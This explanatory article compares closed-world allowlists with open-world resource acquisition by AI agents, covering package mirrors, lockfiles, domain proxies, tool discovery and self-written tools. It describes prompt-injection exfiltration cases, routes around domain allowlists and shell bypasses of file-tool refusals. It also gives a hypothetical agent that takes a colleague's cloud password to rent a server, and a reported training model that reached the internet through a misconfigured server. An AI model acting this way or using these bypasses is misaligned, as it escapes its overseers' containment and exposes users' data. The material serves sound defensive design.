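# Closed-world and open-world resource acquisition by AI agents

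## What it means for an agent to acquire resources

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by running code, calling tools and reading the results. It acquires a resource when it gains the use of something it did not have when its task began, such as a software package, a login or a rented server. Designers disagree about how free agents should be to do this. A closed-world design allows only resources approved in advance, while an open-world design lets the agent find, install, make or buy anything not specifically forbidden. Most products fall between the two, and where they fall affects both how much an agent can get done and how much damage it can do.

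Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required four properties instead of choosing one definition. A system had to work with little supervision, pursue high-level goals through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment (in practice, have write access to a computer and a choice of tools), and handle vague instructions across different tasks.

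Agents run short in mid-task largely because their needs are not known in advance. The programmer of a conventional program lists the components it needs before anyone runs it. A user who types "get the figures out of these old reports" lists nothing, and nobody knows what the job requires until the agent opens the first file. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) draws a similar contrast between ordinary operating systems, which assume programs with explicit control flow, and agents, which choose tools and revise their plans as they go, so the set of tools may change while the agent runs.

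Whether an agent has a resource should be judged by what the agent can do with it, not by who owns it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an agent's effective authority at time *t* as the set of operation–resource pairs ("read" with "customer database", for example) that the agent can cause the system to perform at *t*, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. If we call this set *E*(*t*), the agent has acquired whatever is in *E*(*t*) but was not in *E*(0). Under this definition, an agent holds a password if it can read the file containing it, even if the person who left it there never meant to share it.

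Specifying the starting set takes some care. *Lingering Authority* (2026) divides it into the tools, privileges, resources and contextual constraints present at the outset, and treats later grants as additions. But one tool can give an agent access to many resources, so a short list of tools can understate what the agent can reach. The most extreme case is the shell, the command line through which an agent can start almost any program on the machine.

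### The kinds of resource

Packages are bundles of ready-made code. Agents usually get them from a registry, a catalogue for finding and downloading packages, tools or skills. PyPI is a registry for Python, and npm is one for JavaScript. An agent can fetch a package with one command, and the package's code then runs with whatever access the agent has.

Tools are functions the model can call, such as a database search or a command that sends an email. Many are provided by MCP servers, which are programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 such servers in the company's own directory and over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. A user or administrator typically connects the server, and the agent can then call its tools. The Model Context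 Protocol specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires the host application to get the user's consent before calling one. According to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce this requirement, so compliance depends on whoever builds the application.

Tool registries range from public to tightly curated. The official MCP Registry, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched in preview that September, is public and stores descriptions that point to packages held elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the registry checks that a publisher controls the name it publishes under, but leaves code scanning to the package registries and to the marketplaces built on top. For a more curated approach, AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP01 Implement tool registry and catalog management* advises companies to keep a single catalogue and reject undocumented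 tools. Agents can also search for tools themselves. In the pattern described in *Tool/Agent Registry* by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, an agent queries the catalogue by capability and price, and the catalogue can grow into a marketplace. CSIRO also notes that a central catalogue is a single point of failure and may be tampered with.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. In the Agent Skills format, the agent sees only each skill's name and description at startup. It reads the full instructions when a task matches, then runs any scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill that supplied missing know-how. The company's model Claude understood PDF files well but had limited ability to fill in PDF forms, so Anthropic's engineers wrote a skill that included a script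 for extracting a form's fields.

Whether a skill also gives an agent new authority depends on the system that runs the agent. In *Agent libOS* (2026), loading a skill can change what an agent can attempt, but every attempt to access an existing file or service still goes through the same permission checks as before. Products in daily use have looser controls. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and found that the model's output runs with the computer user's full authority, whether the model is following that user or a skill it has just downloaded.

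Websites and data need no installation, since the agent only fetches and reads them. Reading alone is risky because a page may contain a prompt injection, which is planted text that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions.

Credentials and accounts mostly come from people. An operator gives the agent a password, an access token or, more carefully, a stand-in for one. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes cloud sessions in which the user's real credential for GitHub, the code-hosting site, stays outside the agent's machine. The agent holds a limited substitute, which an intermediary server swaps for the real one when a request leaves the machine. The agent can upload changes only to the branch of the code it is working on. An agent might also find a credential in a file or sign up for an account on its own.

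Money and computing power are hard to separate. Agents consume tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and Li and colleagues observe that tokens are both a computing resource and an expense. An agent uses more computing power when it starts extra processes or sub-agents. If it has the login to a cloud account, it can also rent servers, which spends someone's money even if nobody gave the agent a budget.

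### Closed and open worlds

The terms "closed-world" and "open-world" come from logic and databases and are older than AI agents. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, usually dated 1978 because it appeared in a book that year), Reiter asked what a question-answering program should conclude when it finds no record of something. In Reiter's example, if an airline database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the sensible conclusion is that it does not. This is the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the program cannot prove from its records as false. Under the open-world assumption, the answer would be "unknown".

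Closure saves the work of listing flights that do not exist, which far outnumber those that do. But as Reiter stated, it presumes total knowledge of the domain. If a clerk forgets to enter a real flight, the program will report that the flight does not exist.

For agents, the distinction between closed and open worlds concerns what is permitted rather than what is true. Let *A* be the list of approved resources and *D* the list of forbidden ones. In a closed-world design, the agent may acquire a resource *r* only if *r* is in *A*, while in an open-world design it may acquire *r* unless *r* is in *D*. Nearly all resources are on neither list, and the closed-world design forbids acquiring them while the open-world design permits it.

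The analogy with databases is loose in two places. First, an allowlist (the usual name for *A*) doesn't imply that unlisted packages are bad, so a missing package makes the list too short for some task, whereas a missing flight makes the database factually wrong. Second, Reiter's open world can leave a question undecided, but an agent's request for a package must be either allowed or refused, and an open-world design allows it.

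### A range with several settings

Real products offer different degrees of openness. Anthropic gives its cloud sessions four levels of network access: None, Trusted (the default, an allowlist of package registries and development sites), Full, and Custom, where the user writes the list. Docker's *Policies* describes a setup that closely fits the open-world design. One wildcard rule lets an agent's sandbox (the enclosed environment where its code runs) send traffic anywhere, though the user can still block particular hosts.

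Openness can also change during a task. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the user's setup scripts in the cloud version of the coding agent Codex run with full internet access, but the connection is off by default once the agent takes over. A user who turns it back on can limit the agent to requests that fetch material rather than send or change it. This arrangement works well for needs that someone foresaw but does little for those the agent discovers while working.

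A single system can be closed in one respect and open in another. Anthropic's Trusted level is closed with respect to sites, because the agent can reach only the listed domains through the session's network. But it is nearly open with respect to packages, because the list includes PyPI and npm, where members of the public can publish. Traffic to tools on connected MCP servers runs through Anthropic's own servers and skips the allowlist. GitHub also has a separate channel, so a session set to None can still work on the code attached to it. Computing power is limited to roughly four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, however open the network is.

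OpenAI similarly separates the settings for network access and tool use. According to its *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default when Codex runs on a user's own computer. Calls to connected tools have their own approval rules, and calls to tools labelled as destructive always need a person's approval.

One setting can undermine another. Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents and found that they could write a file through the shell after the file tool had refused, because the check applied only to that tool. Likewise, a cap on the resources of the agent's own machine does little to limit the agent if it has open network access and a login for a cloud provider. Spending limits look like the weakest of these settings. Li and colleagues looked for 116 operating-system mechanisms in agents and found 65 missing, including resource quotas.

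### One request under four regimes

Suppose a company asks an agent to extract the tables from a folder of reports saved in a word-processor format that went out of use decades ago. The agent opens the first file and gets gibberish. It needs a parser, a program that turns the raw file into readable text and tables, but its machine has none for this format. It searches and finds only one candidate, a small package on a public registry by an author nobody at the company has heard of.

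Under an allowlist of packages, the request fails because no one thought to approve a parser for an obsolete format. A person may learn of the failure. For example, when the firewall around GitHub's Copilot agent blocks a request, a warning appears in the changes that the agent submits for review. Someone can then inspect the package and add it to the list, but the job waits until that happens. The agent may instead write a parser itself in the programming language it already has, because the allowlist restricts only what comes in from outside. However, a parser written from scratch for an obscure format may well get some of the tables wrong.

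With free acquisition, the agent installs the package. This is much quicker than the alternatives if the package is sound, but any malicious code in it would run with the agent's access to the company's files and passwords. The agent might instead upload the reports to a conversion website, which would solve the parsing problem but disclose confidential documents to outsiders.

Under a signature check, the agent may choose any parser whose package comes with a valid attestation, a signed statement about how that particular file was produced. The hobbyist's package probably has none, so the check would reject it even if the code is harmless. It would also accept a package with a valid attestation whose author had put malicious code in it.

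In a sandbox with open installation, the agent installs the unknown parser in an environment that contains copies of the reports and no passwords. Malicious code can damage the copies, but it has little to steal, and it cannot send data out if outgoing connections are closed after the download. The sandbox does not detect or correct figures that the parser has altered, so any such errors remain in the tables taken out at the end.

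### Two different dangers

Two things can go wrong when an agent acquires resources, and a safeguard against one may be useless against the other.

An agent may acquire a harmful resource. The parser might contain malware, or its instructions might contain a prompt injection. OpenAI illustrates the problem with a bug report that asks for help with a failing script. An agent told to fix the bug runs the script, which sends the description of the latest code change to an attacker's server. Whoever wrote the report intended the harm, and the agent ran the script because doing so looked like part of its job.

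The agent may also take more than it should, even when every resource is free of malware. Suppose the allowlist blocks the parser, and the agent notices a colleague's cloud password in the same folder as the reports. It logs in, rents a server, installs the parser there, converts the files and leaves the server running. AI safety researchers call the general pattern power-seeking, which means acquiring or keeping resources and influence beyond what the assigned task needs. The term describes the agent's conduct, and using it doesn't require a theory of what, if anything, the agent wants.

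GitHub cites both dangers as reasons for Copilot's firewall, warning that code could leak through "surprising behavior from Copilot" or through malicious instructions that somebody gives it.

Scanning packages for malware would not have caught the borrowed password, and a spending cap would have limited the server bill without stopping a poisoned parser. Excess also often shows only in the total, since each login or server can look reasonable on its own. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a system that quarantines each new resource once the provider has created it, and admits it only if the agent's combined holdings, including the new resource, would stay within set limits.

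The dangers can also occur together. An outsider might plant text that instructs an agent to collect every password it can find, causing the agent to take more than it should. Either a filter that caught the text or a rule that blocked the agent's access to the passwords would prevent the theft.

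## The case for using only vetted resources

The main argument for closed-world design predates AI agents and concerns what happens when the person who writes the rules makes a mistake. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for computer security, which universities still teach, for example in *CSE 127* (Levchenko, 2017). One is "fail-safe defaults", which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, designers base access on permission rather than exclusion, so a program can reach nothing until a rule allows it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

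A mistake in an allowlist tends to block something useful, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a blocklist tends to let in something harmful, which normal use may never reveal. If a company leaves a good package off its allowlist, some job stalls. If it leaves a bad package off its blocklist, the agent may install the package and finish the job without anyone noticing a problem.

A blocklist also has to cover every harmful package, including ones not yet uploaded, and an attacker can evade it by uploading a blocked package again under another name. An allowlist only has to include what the work requires.

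Refusing unvetted resources can be the better choice even when few of them are harmful. Suppose an agent requests a package that nobody has reviewed. Let *q* be the probability that it is harmful, *H* the damage it would then do, and *D* the cost of refusing it if it is harmless, which is usually a delay. Refusing costs (1 − *q*)*D* on average and admitting costs *qH*, so refusing is better whenever *q*/(1 − *q*) is greater than *D*/*H*. If a delay costs $100 and a leaked customer database costs $1 million (both figures are invented), refusing is better if more than about one such package in 10,000 is harmful. This threshold depends heavily on *H*, so a design that limited the possible damage would weaken the case for refusing.

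Least privilege, another of the eight principles, holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. This is useful for agents because the limit holds even when the model fails to detect an attack. For example, a prompt injection may cause an agent to try to send a customer database to an attacker. The security company PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that the theft will probably fail if the sandbox cannot route traffic to a server that the attacker controls.

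One step in the 1975 argument applies less well to agents. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded refusal as safe because people would detect it quickly, and a human user who can't open a file usually complains. An agent that can't install a parser may write a poor one and deliver the tables without mentioning the problem, in which case the mistake in the list also goes unnoticed. A closed-world design for agents must therefore report refusals to a person, as GitHub's Copilot firewall does by adding a warning to the agent's work.

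### Lists of domains and limits on requests

A domain allowlist filters egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox. When the agent's code requests a page on pypi.org, the request first goes to a proxy, an intermediary server outside the sandbox. The proxy forwards the request if the domain is on the list and drops it otherwise.

This does little good if the code can get around it. Complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, requires the system to check every access to every object. The coding agents that Li and colleagues tested broke this rule for files, because the shell could make writes that the file tool had refused. A proxy can do better if it is the sandbox's only route to the network, because the shell, the installed packages and the agent's own scripts must then all go through it.

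Small details in allowlist entries can change what an agent can reach. *Internet Access*, which documents the network settings of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, explains that "api.example.com" allows only that address, while ".example.com" allows the whole domain and all its subdomains.

The proxy can also limit what the agent does at an approved site by restricting the methods its web requests use. GET retrieves a page, HEAD retrieves only information about the page, and OPTIONS checks what the server will accept. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE normally send, change or remove something. In Codex, a user can block everything except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The poisoned bug report in OpenAI's example relied on POST, so this setting would have stopped it even if the attacker's server had been on the list. Most web traffic is encrypted, however. A proxy can identify a request's domain without decrypting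 the traffic, but restricting methods or specific pages requires a more intrusive proxy that does decrypt it.

### From domains to exact files

An internal package mirror is a server on which a company keeps its own copies of packages. The company points the agent's installer at the mirror and blocks the public registry. This restricts the agent to vetted packages only if the mirror is curated, meaning that somebody has approved every package on it. Some mirrors instead fetch any package from the public registry the first time someone requests it, which saves bandwidth but still lets the agent install any public package.

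An approved package can change after approval, so developers pin it by requesting a specific version, such as 2.1.4, instead of the newest. If an attacker takes over the project and publishes a malicious 2.1.5, the agent does not install it. But the package may depend on ten others, which have dependencies of their own, and pinning only the first package can leave all of these free to change.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in the dependency chain and usually a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The installer computes the hash again after downloading the file and stops if the two differ, so nobody can swap the file on the registry or in transit without detection. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was locked. If the file was already malicious then, the installer will fetch the same malicious version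 every time.

The agent also must not be able to rewrite the lockfile. Many installers update it automatically when someone adds a package, which is convenient for a programmer but would let an agent add packages nobody has vetted. npm has a stricter command that stops with an error if the lockfile and the project's stated requirements disagree, but an agent that can edit both files can make them agree. The company therefore needs to keep the approved copy somewhere the agent can't edit it.

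Designers can fix the list of tools in much the same way. Before the run starts, the application gives the model descriptions of the approved tools, and it rejects calls to any others. It can also store a hash of each description and block any tool whose description changes until a person has reviewed it. This works less well for tools on someone else's server, because the operator may replace the code without changing the tool's name or description, and the application can't inspect that code.

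### What Codex and Kiro permit

Current coding agents offer some of these controls as built-in settings. In Codex's cloud version, a user who turns on internet access for the agent chooses one of three starting lists of allowed domains. "None" is empty, and the user adds domains by hand. "Common dependencies" contains 71 domains that developers often need for downloading and building software. "All" permits every domain.

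OpenAI offers the ready-made list of domains because finding the right ones can take some trial and error. The company also promises to keep the list up to date, so a user who picks it accepts OpenAI's judgement about future entries as well as present ones.

Kiro's lowest access level, "Connections access only", lets the agent copy code from GitHub and open or update pull requests (proposed changes for a person to review). This traffic goes through Kiro's gateway. Kiro's documentation recommends this level for tasks that need nothing else from outside, and the sandbox cannot function with less. The next level, "Common dependencies", adds package registries and development sites. "Open internet" removes the restrictions, and a user can write a custom list instead.

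Kiro's "Common dependencies" list contains all 71 domains on Codex's list of the same name, including pypi.org, npmjs.org and github.com, plus two that belong to Amazon. This overlap suggests that one list derives from the other, or both from a common source, so counting them as two independent rounds of vetting would be a mistake.

### OpenAI's offline web

The fullest recent attempt at a closed world applies to training models rather than to their daily use. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had cut live internet access from all training of its most capable models, after a model in training got online through a misconfigured server in September. The models now practise browsing and searching on a cached copy of the web, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026).

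According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), the agents' sandboxes can reach only offline resources, which include web pages that OpenAI has already indexed and stored. They have no access to the live internet, the other sandboxes or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI's three reasons for the decision: the current state of alignment research, of monitoring systems and of the security of internet infrastructure. In other words, developers can't yet be sure that a model will behave, that they will catch it if it doesn't, or that other people's servers will withstand it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The company distinguishes this research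 from customers' use of its released models, so a Codex user can still choose "All". OpenAI means the decision to last only until it has better safeguards.

Unlike a domain list, a cached web lets an agent read pages without contacting outside servers. On the live web, even reading a page sends a request to someone else's server, and that request can carry information. With a cache, the request goes only to OpenAI's copy, so the agent can practise searching without sending anything to outsiders. It also can't buy a server or open an account through a stored copy of a page.

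A fixed cache also suits training especially well, because the developer can choose tasks whose answers are in it, whereas a customer may ask about something that happened that morning. Cached pages still need to be vetted, because they keep any false claims or planted instructions they had when they were copied.

Some connections remain because OpenAI still has to run and monitor the experiments. This falls short of what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete isolation, in which no information or control can flow between compartments. 机器之心 notes that the safeguards have to keep agents from using these connections to get around the restrictions.

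OpenAI had begun to prepare for this in the summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes network controls designed so that breaking into one workload or supporting service does not by itself give internet access. This design resembles the 1975 principle of separation of privilege, which recommends locks that need two keys, so that one accident or deception is not enough to open them. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, applying the principle of least privilege to a research cluster.

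OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the August measures alone. Ammon News quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who doubted that the safety benefits of separating AI data centres from the internet would justify the overhead for a company acting alone. Adler was picturing research teams having to work inside the data centres. OpenAI avoided that by cutting off the agents' sandboxes and keeping the links its staff use, which involves less overhead but leaves more to defend.

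Others have taken similar steps. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October, Constantin reports. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a customer version in which ChatGPT searches OpenAI's stored pages instead of the live web. The product is for organisations with strict data-handling rules and is meant to limit the use of outside search providers rather than to contain a model.

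### What a short list makes reachable

Most deployed agents have a list of approved domains rather than a cached copy of the web, and such a list can be much more open than it looks. For example, a company that gives its agent a Python interpreter and access to only PyPI and GitHub seems to have created a very closed world.

An agent restricted to approved sites can fetch anything that people have published on them. If only the company's staff can publish on a site, the company can control how much is there. But the public can publish on PyPI and GitHub, so the material available to the agent there grows every day without anyone at the company approving it. With an interpreter, the agent can also run what it fetches, including a stranger's code, on the company's machine.

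An allowlist of packages blocked the parser in the earlier example, but under the two-site list the agent installs it from PyPI. If the author had put it only on GitHub, the agent could download the source code and run that. The installer also fetches whatever other packages the parser depends on, and some packages run their own code during installation, before the agent has used them.

Besides packages, the agent can get data sets, skills and the code for MCP servers from GitHub, and it can start those servers inside its own sandbox. The list still mainly keeps out live services, such as other websites, accounts on them and rented computers. But the agent can reach other websites indirectly if its credential allows it to add automated jobs on GitHub. These jobs run on GitHub's machines, which have their own internet access, so they can fetch a page from anywhere and save it where the agent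 can read it.

Approving whole registries undercuts the argument from fail-safe defaults. The company blocks every site it has not approved, but from an approved registry the agent can download any package that the registry's staff have not removed. The company's allowlist of sites therefore in effect relies on a blocklist within each registry. A malicious package that nobody has thought about gets in, which is the kind of mistake Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to avoid.

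Agents can also leak data through the sites they download resources from. PromptArmor warns that a prompt injection can make an agent publish confidential files as an npm package or upload them to a public GitHub page, and that an attacker can also use GitHub to send the agent further instructions. Keeping the user's passwords out of the sandbox does not prevent the leak, because the attacker can put their own login in the injected text. PromptArmor sells security services and so has an interest in the problem, but its reasoning is easy to check, since anyone can open a free npm account and publish a package.

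Broad allowlist entries increase the risk. PromptArmor advises against approving all of amazonaws.com, because any customer of Amazon's cloud, including an attacker, can register storage under that domain. Kiro's "Common dependencies" list includes amazonaws.com without a leading dot. In a custom list, that form would exclude subdomains, but here it probably covers them, because customers' storage is at subdomains and the entry would be of little use without them.

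### Narrower lists

Defenders of closed-world design can reply that this counts against careless lists, not against restricting agents to a list. PromptArmor itself concludes that companies should approve only what the job requires, make each entry as narrow as possible and block everything else. Following that advice would mean replacing both entries on the two-site list.

The company can replace PyPI with a curated mirror, so that the agent can install only approved packages and has no public registry to publish to. It can also put GitHub behind a gateway that allows access only to named repositories (a repository is one project's store of code). A lockfile narrows the list further, to individual files identified by their hashes, so newly uploaded packages won't match anything on it. In the notation above, the company is again approving resources instead of sites, so it no longer matters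 how fast *P*(*s*) grows.

Vetting resources takes a lot of reading. A modest project can easily pull in hundreds of packages through its dependencies, and someone has to decide whether to approve each one, then decide again whenever a new version comes out.

Read-only access is a simpler remedy, but it prevents less harm. Allowing only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests stops an agent from publishing a package on npm or sending code to GitHub in the usual way. It does not stop the agent from downloading a malicious package, because package downloads use GET. It can also block harmless work, because Git, the program most developers use to copy code from GitHub, normally sends a POST request even when it is only downloading.

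It also does not fully stop data from leaving, because a web address can itself contain data. PromptArmor gives the example of Google Forms, which accepts answers written into a link. An agent can fill in an attacker's form just by fetching such a link on docs.google.com, and google.com is on both the Codex and Kiro lists. OpenAI has built a safeguard against such leaks that warns the user before opening a link it has not verified. The company says the safeguard is meant to protect against leaks through the address and does not guarantee that the page is trustworthy.

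Together, the mirror, the lockfile and the gateway make the agent's world about as closed as the two-site list first made it look. The agent again can't get the hobbyist's parser, so work on the old reports has to wait until somebody has read the parser's code.

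## The case for letting agents find and make their own resources

Supporters of open-world design argue that the wait for the parser is an ordinary result of working from a list, because nobody can write down an agent's needs before it starts. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) gives the example of the request "Debug the file". The agent has to read the file, analyse the code and run it, and it finds out what it needs next only as it works. If the designer didn't load the right tool, the agent can't finish. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes the alternative as adapting the toolset to the task instead of keeping it fixed.

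Lists also become outdated, which can make them a security risk. Suppose a company has approved version 2.1.4 of a package, and the author then fixes a security hole in 2.1.5. Pinning the package to 2.1.4 would have protected the company if an attacker had published 2.1.5, but here it leaves the company vulnerable until somebody reviews the new version. An agent with open access could install the fix the same day.

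Curation also takes reviewers' time. Suppose a project uses 400 packages, each with six releases a year, and a reviewer spends half an hour on each release, which is not long to look for hidden malware. The reviews would take 1,200 hours a year. A large company can use the same reviews for many projects, but a small one will probably use somebody else's list or none.

### Who keeps the list

Whoever keeps a list of tools decides which tools its users can have and which suppliers can reach those users. CSIRO warns that a central registry can lock its users into one vendor.

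The worry is greatest when the company that approves tools also sells them. It has a reason to approve its own products quickly and review a rival's slowly, and outsiders would struggle to prove favouritism because careful reviews are also slow. Amazon's Kiro, for example, adds two Amazon domains to the default list it otherwise shares with Codex. This may be simply for the convenience of Amazon's customers, and users can write their own lists. But a rival cloud company can't add itself to the default list, and many users never change it.

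This argument about incentives also applies to open directories, since someone has to decide which results come first. Open-world supporters can answer that an open directory is easier to leave. For example, ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, lets other catalogues use its listings if they link back to it (OpenClaw, *How ClawHub Works*).

### Finding a tool during a task

Skyfire's *From Discovery to Execution* describes a search of this kind. Skyfire sells identity and payment services for agents, so it has a commercial interest in agents that shop around. In its example, a financial analyst asks for data on American pickup truck sales in 2024 but doesn't know who sells it.

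The agent starts with a connection to a directory. It turns the request into keywords, searches, and gets back a list of services with descriptions and details such as prices. Each entry gives the address of an MCP server or a link to an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of the requests a web service accepts. The agent reads the entries and picks one.

Connecting is harder, because many agent frameworks fix the set of tools at launch. Skyfire's workaround is a placeholder tool that takes a server's address and does nothing with it. When the agent's run ends, a separate program checks whether the agent called the placeholder. If so, it adds the address to the agent's list of servers and restarts the agent. The framework then fetches the name, description and input specification of each tool on the server, and the agent calls the one it needs. The address stays on the list,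 so the agent can use the server again without another search.

Some systems can now update an agent's tools without a restart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a Model Context Protocol server can notify the client mid-session that its tools have changed, after which the client fetches the list again. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, found that six fix their tools at the start. At the other extreme, the command-line version of Codex rebuilds its tool list before every call to the model.

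Fei and colleagues designed an agent that searches whenever it notices it lacks a tool, instead of once at the beginning. The agent writes a short request naming the kind of server and the operation it needs. The system converts this text into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. It compares the request with server descriptions, then with the tools on the best-matching servers. If *s* is the similarity to the server and *t* the similarity to the tool, the score is *s* × *t* × max(*s*, *t*). Similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 score 0.384, while 0.7 and 0.7 score 0.343, so for the same total similarity, one strong match scores higher than two moderate ones. If the result doesn't suit the task, the agent rewrites the request and tries again, or concludes that no such tool exists and relies on the model's own knowledge.

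An agent that finds tools as it needs them has much less text to read. Fei and colleagues collected 2,797 tools from 308 servers, and the descriptions alone came to about 248,000 tokens, which a conventional agent would have to read before starting work.

But an agent can also search for tools during a task in a closed world. Those 2,797 tools were a fixed collection. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a search system that sits behind a company's own gateway and works with six common clients, including Claude Code and ChatGPT. The agent sees only two tools, one to search and one to execute what it finds, and the company decides which tools are listed. Search solves the problem of having too many tools to load, but it can't find tools the company hasn't listed. For the agent to find those, outsiders have to be able to add to the directory.

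Search also gives some power to whoever designs the ranking. Fei and colleagues got accurate results when they returned only the top match, but a supplier ranked second would then get no business from that request. The gateway system's search may repeatedly miss a poorly described tool, and nothing in the system detects or corrects this.

### Installing packages and skills

Installing a package takes fewer steps. The agent hits an error or an unreadable file, searches a registry or the web for code that might help, reads the project's page and runs the install command. The installer downloads the package and its dependencies, and the agent tries the job again. To keep the package, the agent adds its name to the project's list of requirements. Everyone who later sets up the project then gets the package that one agent chose in the middle of a task.

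Skills are just as easy to install. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* offers one command that copies a skill from a public code repository for use with Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw and many other agents.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the install command puts the skill's folder in the agent's workspace. OpenClaw checks whether the machine has the programs and settings listed as the skill's requirements, and if so lists the skill for the model. Each listing takes roughly 24 tokens plus the length of the skill's name, description and location, so an agent can have many skills available without using many tokens. OpenClaw also watches the skill folders by default, so a skill added during a session can be ready at the agent's next turn.

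### Agents that write their own tools

An agent that can program may not need to find a tool, because it can write one. The best-known early example is Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues built in 2023 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager wrote short programs for tasks such as mining and crafting, ran them in the game, and corrected them using error messages and the results in the game. It stored the programs that worked in a library, with descriptions, and retrieved them later for similar tasks. CSIRO counts this library as a tool registry, though an unusual one because the agent supplies the entries.

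Some later agents make tools and then discard them. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a coding agent that begins with little more than a shell and is prompted after each step to consider whether a new tool would help. The tools don't have to be general, and the agent mainly reuses them within the same job, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026).

*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Yunjue Agent, a system that keeps the tools it makes. Its tool library starts empty, although its builders provide a way to process images. One component, the Manager, looks in the library for tools that suit the question. If something is missing, a second component writes it as a Python function. A third, the Executor, uses the tools to work on the question. If it finds halfway through that it needs a parser for some type of file, it pauses while the Manager has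 one written, then resumes. Given the old reports, the Yunjue Agent would probably write its own parser rather than look for the hobbyist's.

The system tests a new tool mainly by checking that it runs. If a function raises an error, the system revises it, as it did when a PDF reader failed. The system handles 16 questions at a time, which often produces several versions of the same tool. After each batch, one model groups similar tools and another merges each group into a single version for the library. The system discards tools it didn't use for any question.

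The system made only 97 tools over the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. It needed no new tools when it used this library on two Chinese-language test sets. The most used tools did ordinary things, such as searching the web, fetching the text of a page and evaluating a mathematical expression.

The builders track this by dividing the number of tools made so far, *C*, by the number of tool calls the agent has made, *U*. They prove that *C*/*U* falls towards zero as the system answers more questions, assuming that a finite set of tools is enough for every question in the field. The result follows almost directly from that assumption, because *C* eventually stops growing while *U* keeps rising.

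That assumption seems to conflict with the claim that nobody can list an agent's needs. If 97 tools cover 2,500 hard questions, a company could let an agent build a library, inspect it once and then freeze it. The builders tested the library frozen at several stages and found that accuracy improved little after the first 40% of the questions. But tool-making increased again between questions 2,000 and 2,400, when the subject shifted from mathematics towards social science and other fields. A modest list may therefore be enough for familiar work but fail when the work changes. *SEA-Eval* (2026) calls tool-making a "structural necessity" in open-ended environments, which seems too strong for jobs that stay much the same.

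Running without an error is also a weak test. A parser that silently drops the last column of every table would pass. According to *Mem²Evolve* (2026), another tool-writing system, ToolMaker, adds unit tests, which compare a function's output with an expected answer. This helps if the expected answer is right, but a model that writes both the function and the test may make the same mistake in each. Small errors matter because later work builds on them. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that minor flaws in a tool's first version led to a steep drop in performance on the tasks that used it.

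### What an allowlist can't check

An allowlist checks outside resources by name, address or hash. A tool the agent writes has no source address, and its hash can't be on a list made before the file existed. To block such tools, a company would have to remove the agent's interpreter or have a person approve every script, and either would make a coding agent much less useful.

A self-written tool doesn't necessarily enlarge *E*(*t*), the set of operations the agent can cause the system to perform. It helps the agent make better use of the files, credentials and network access it already has, but it can't open a file or reach a site that the sandbox blocks.

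The allowlist still applies to the packages that a self-made tool depends on. One of the Yunjue Agent's tools for sending web requests lists two public Python packages as dependencies, so it wouldn't work if the company's mirror lacked them. Other "self-made" tools consist largely of outside code. *Phronix* (2026) reports that an agent called Alita generates MCP servers from open-source software, and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how ToolMaker can convert whole public repositories into tools. Malware in the original code could remain in the resulting tools.

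*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that tools that are safe individually can become dangerous in combination. For example, a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends web requests can together leak the records.

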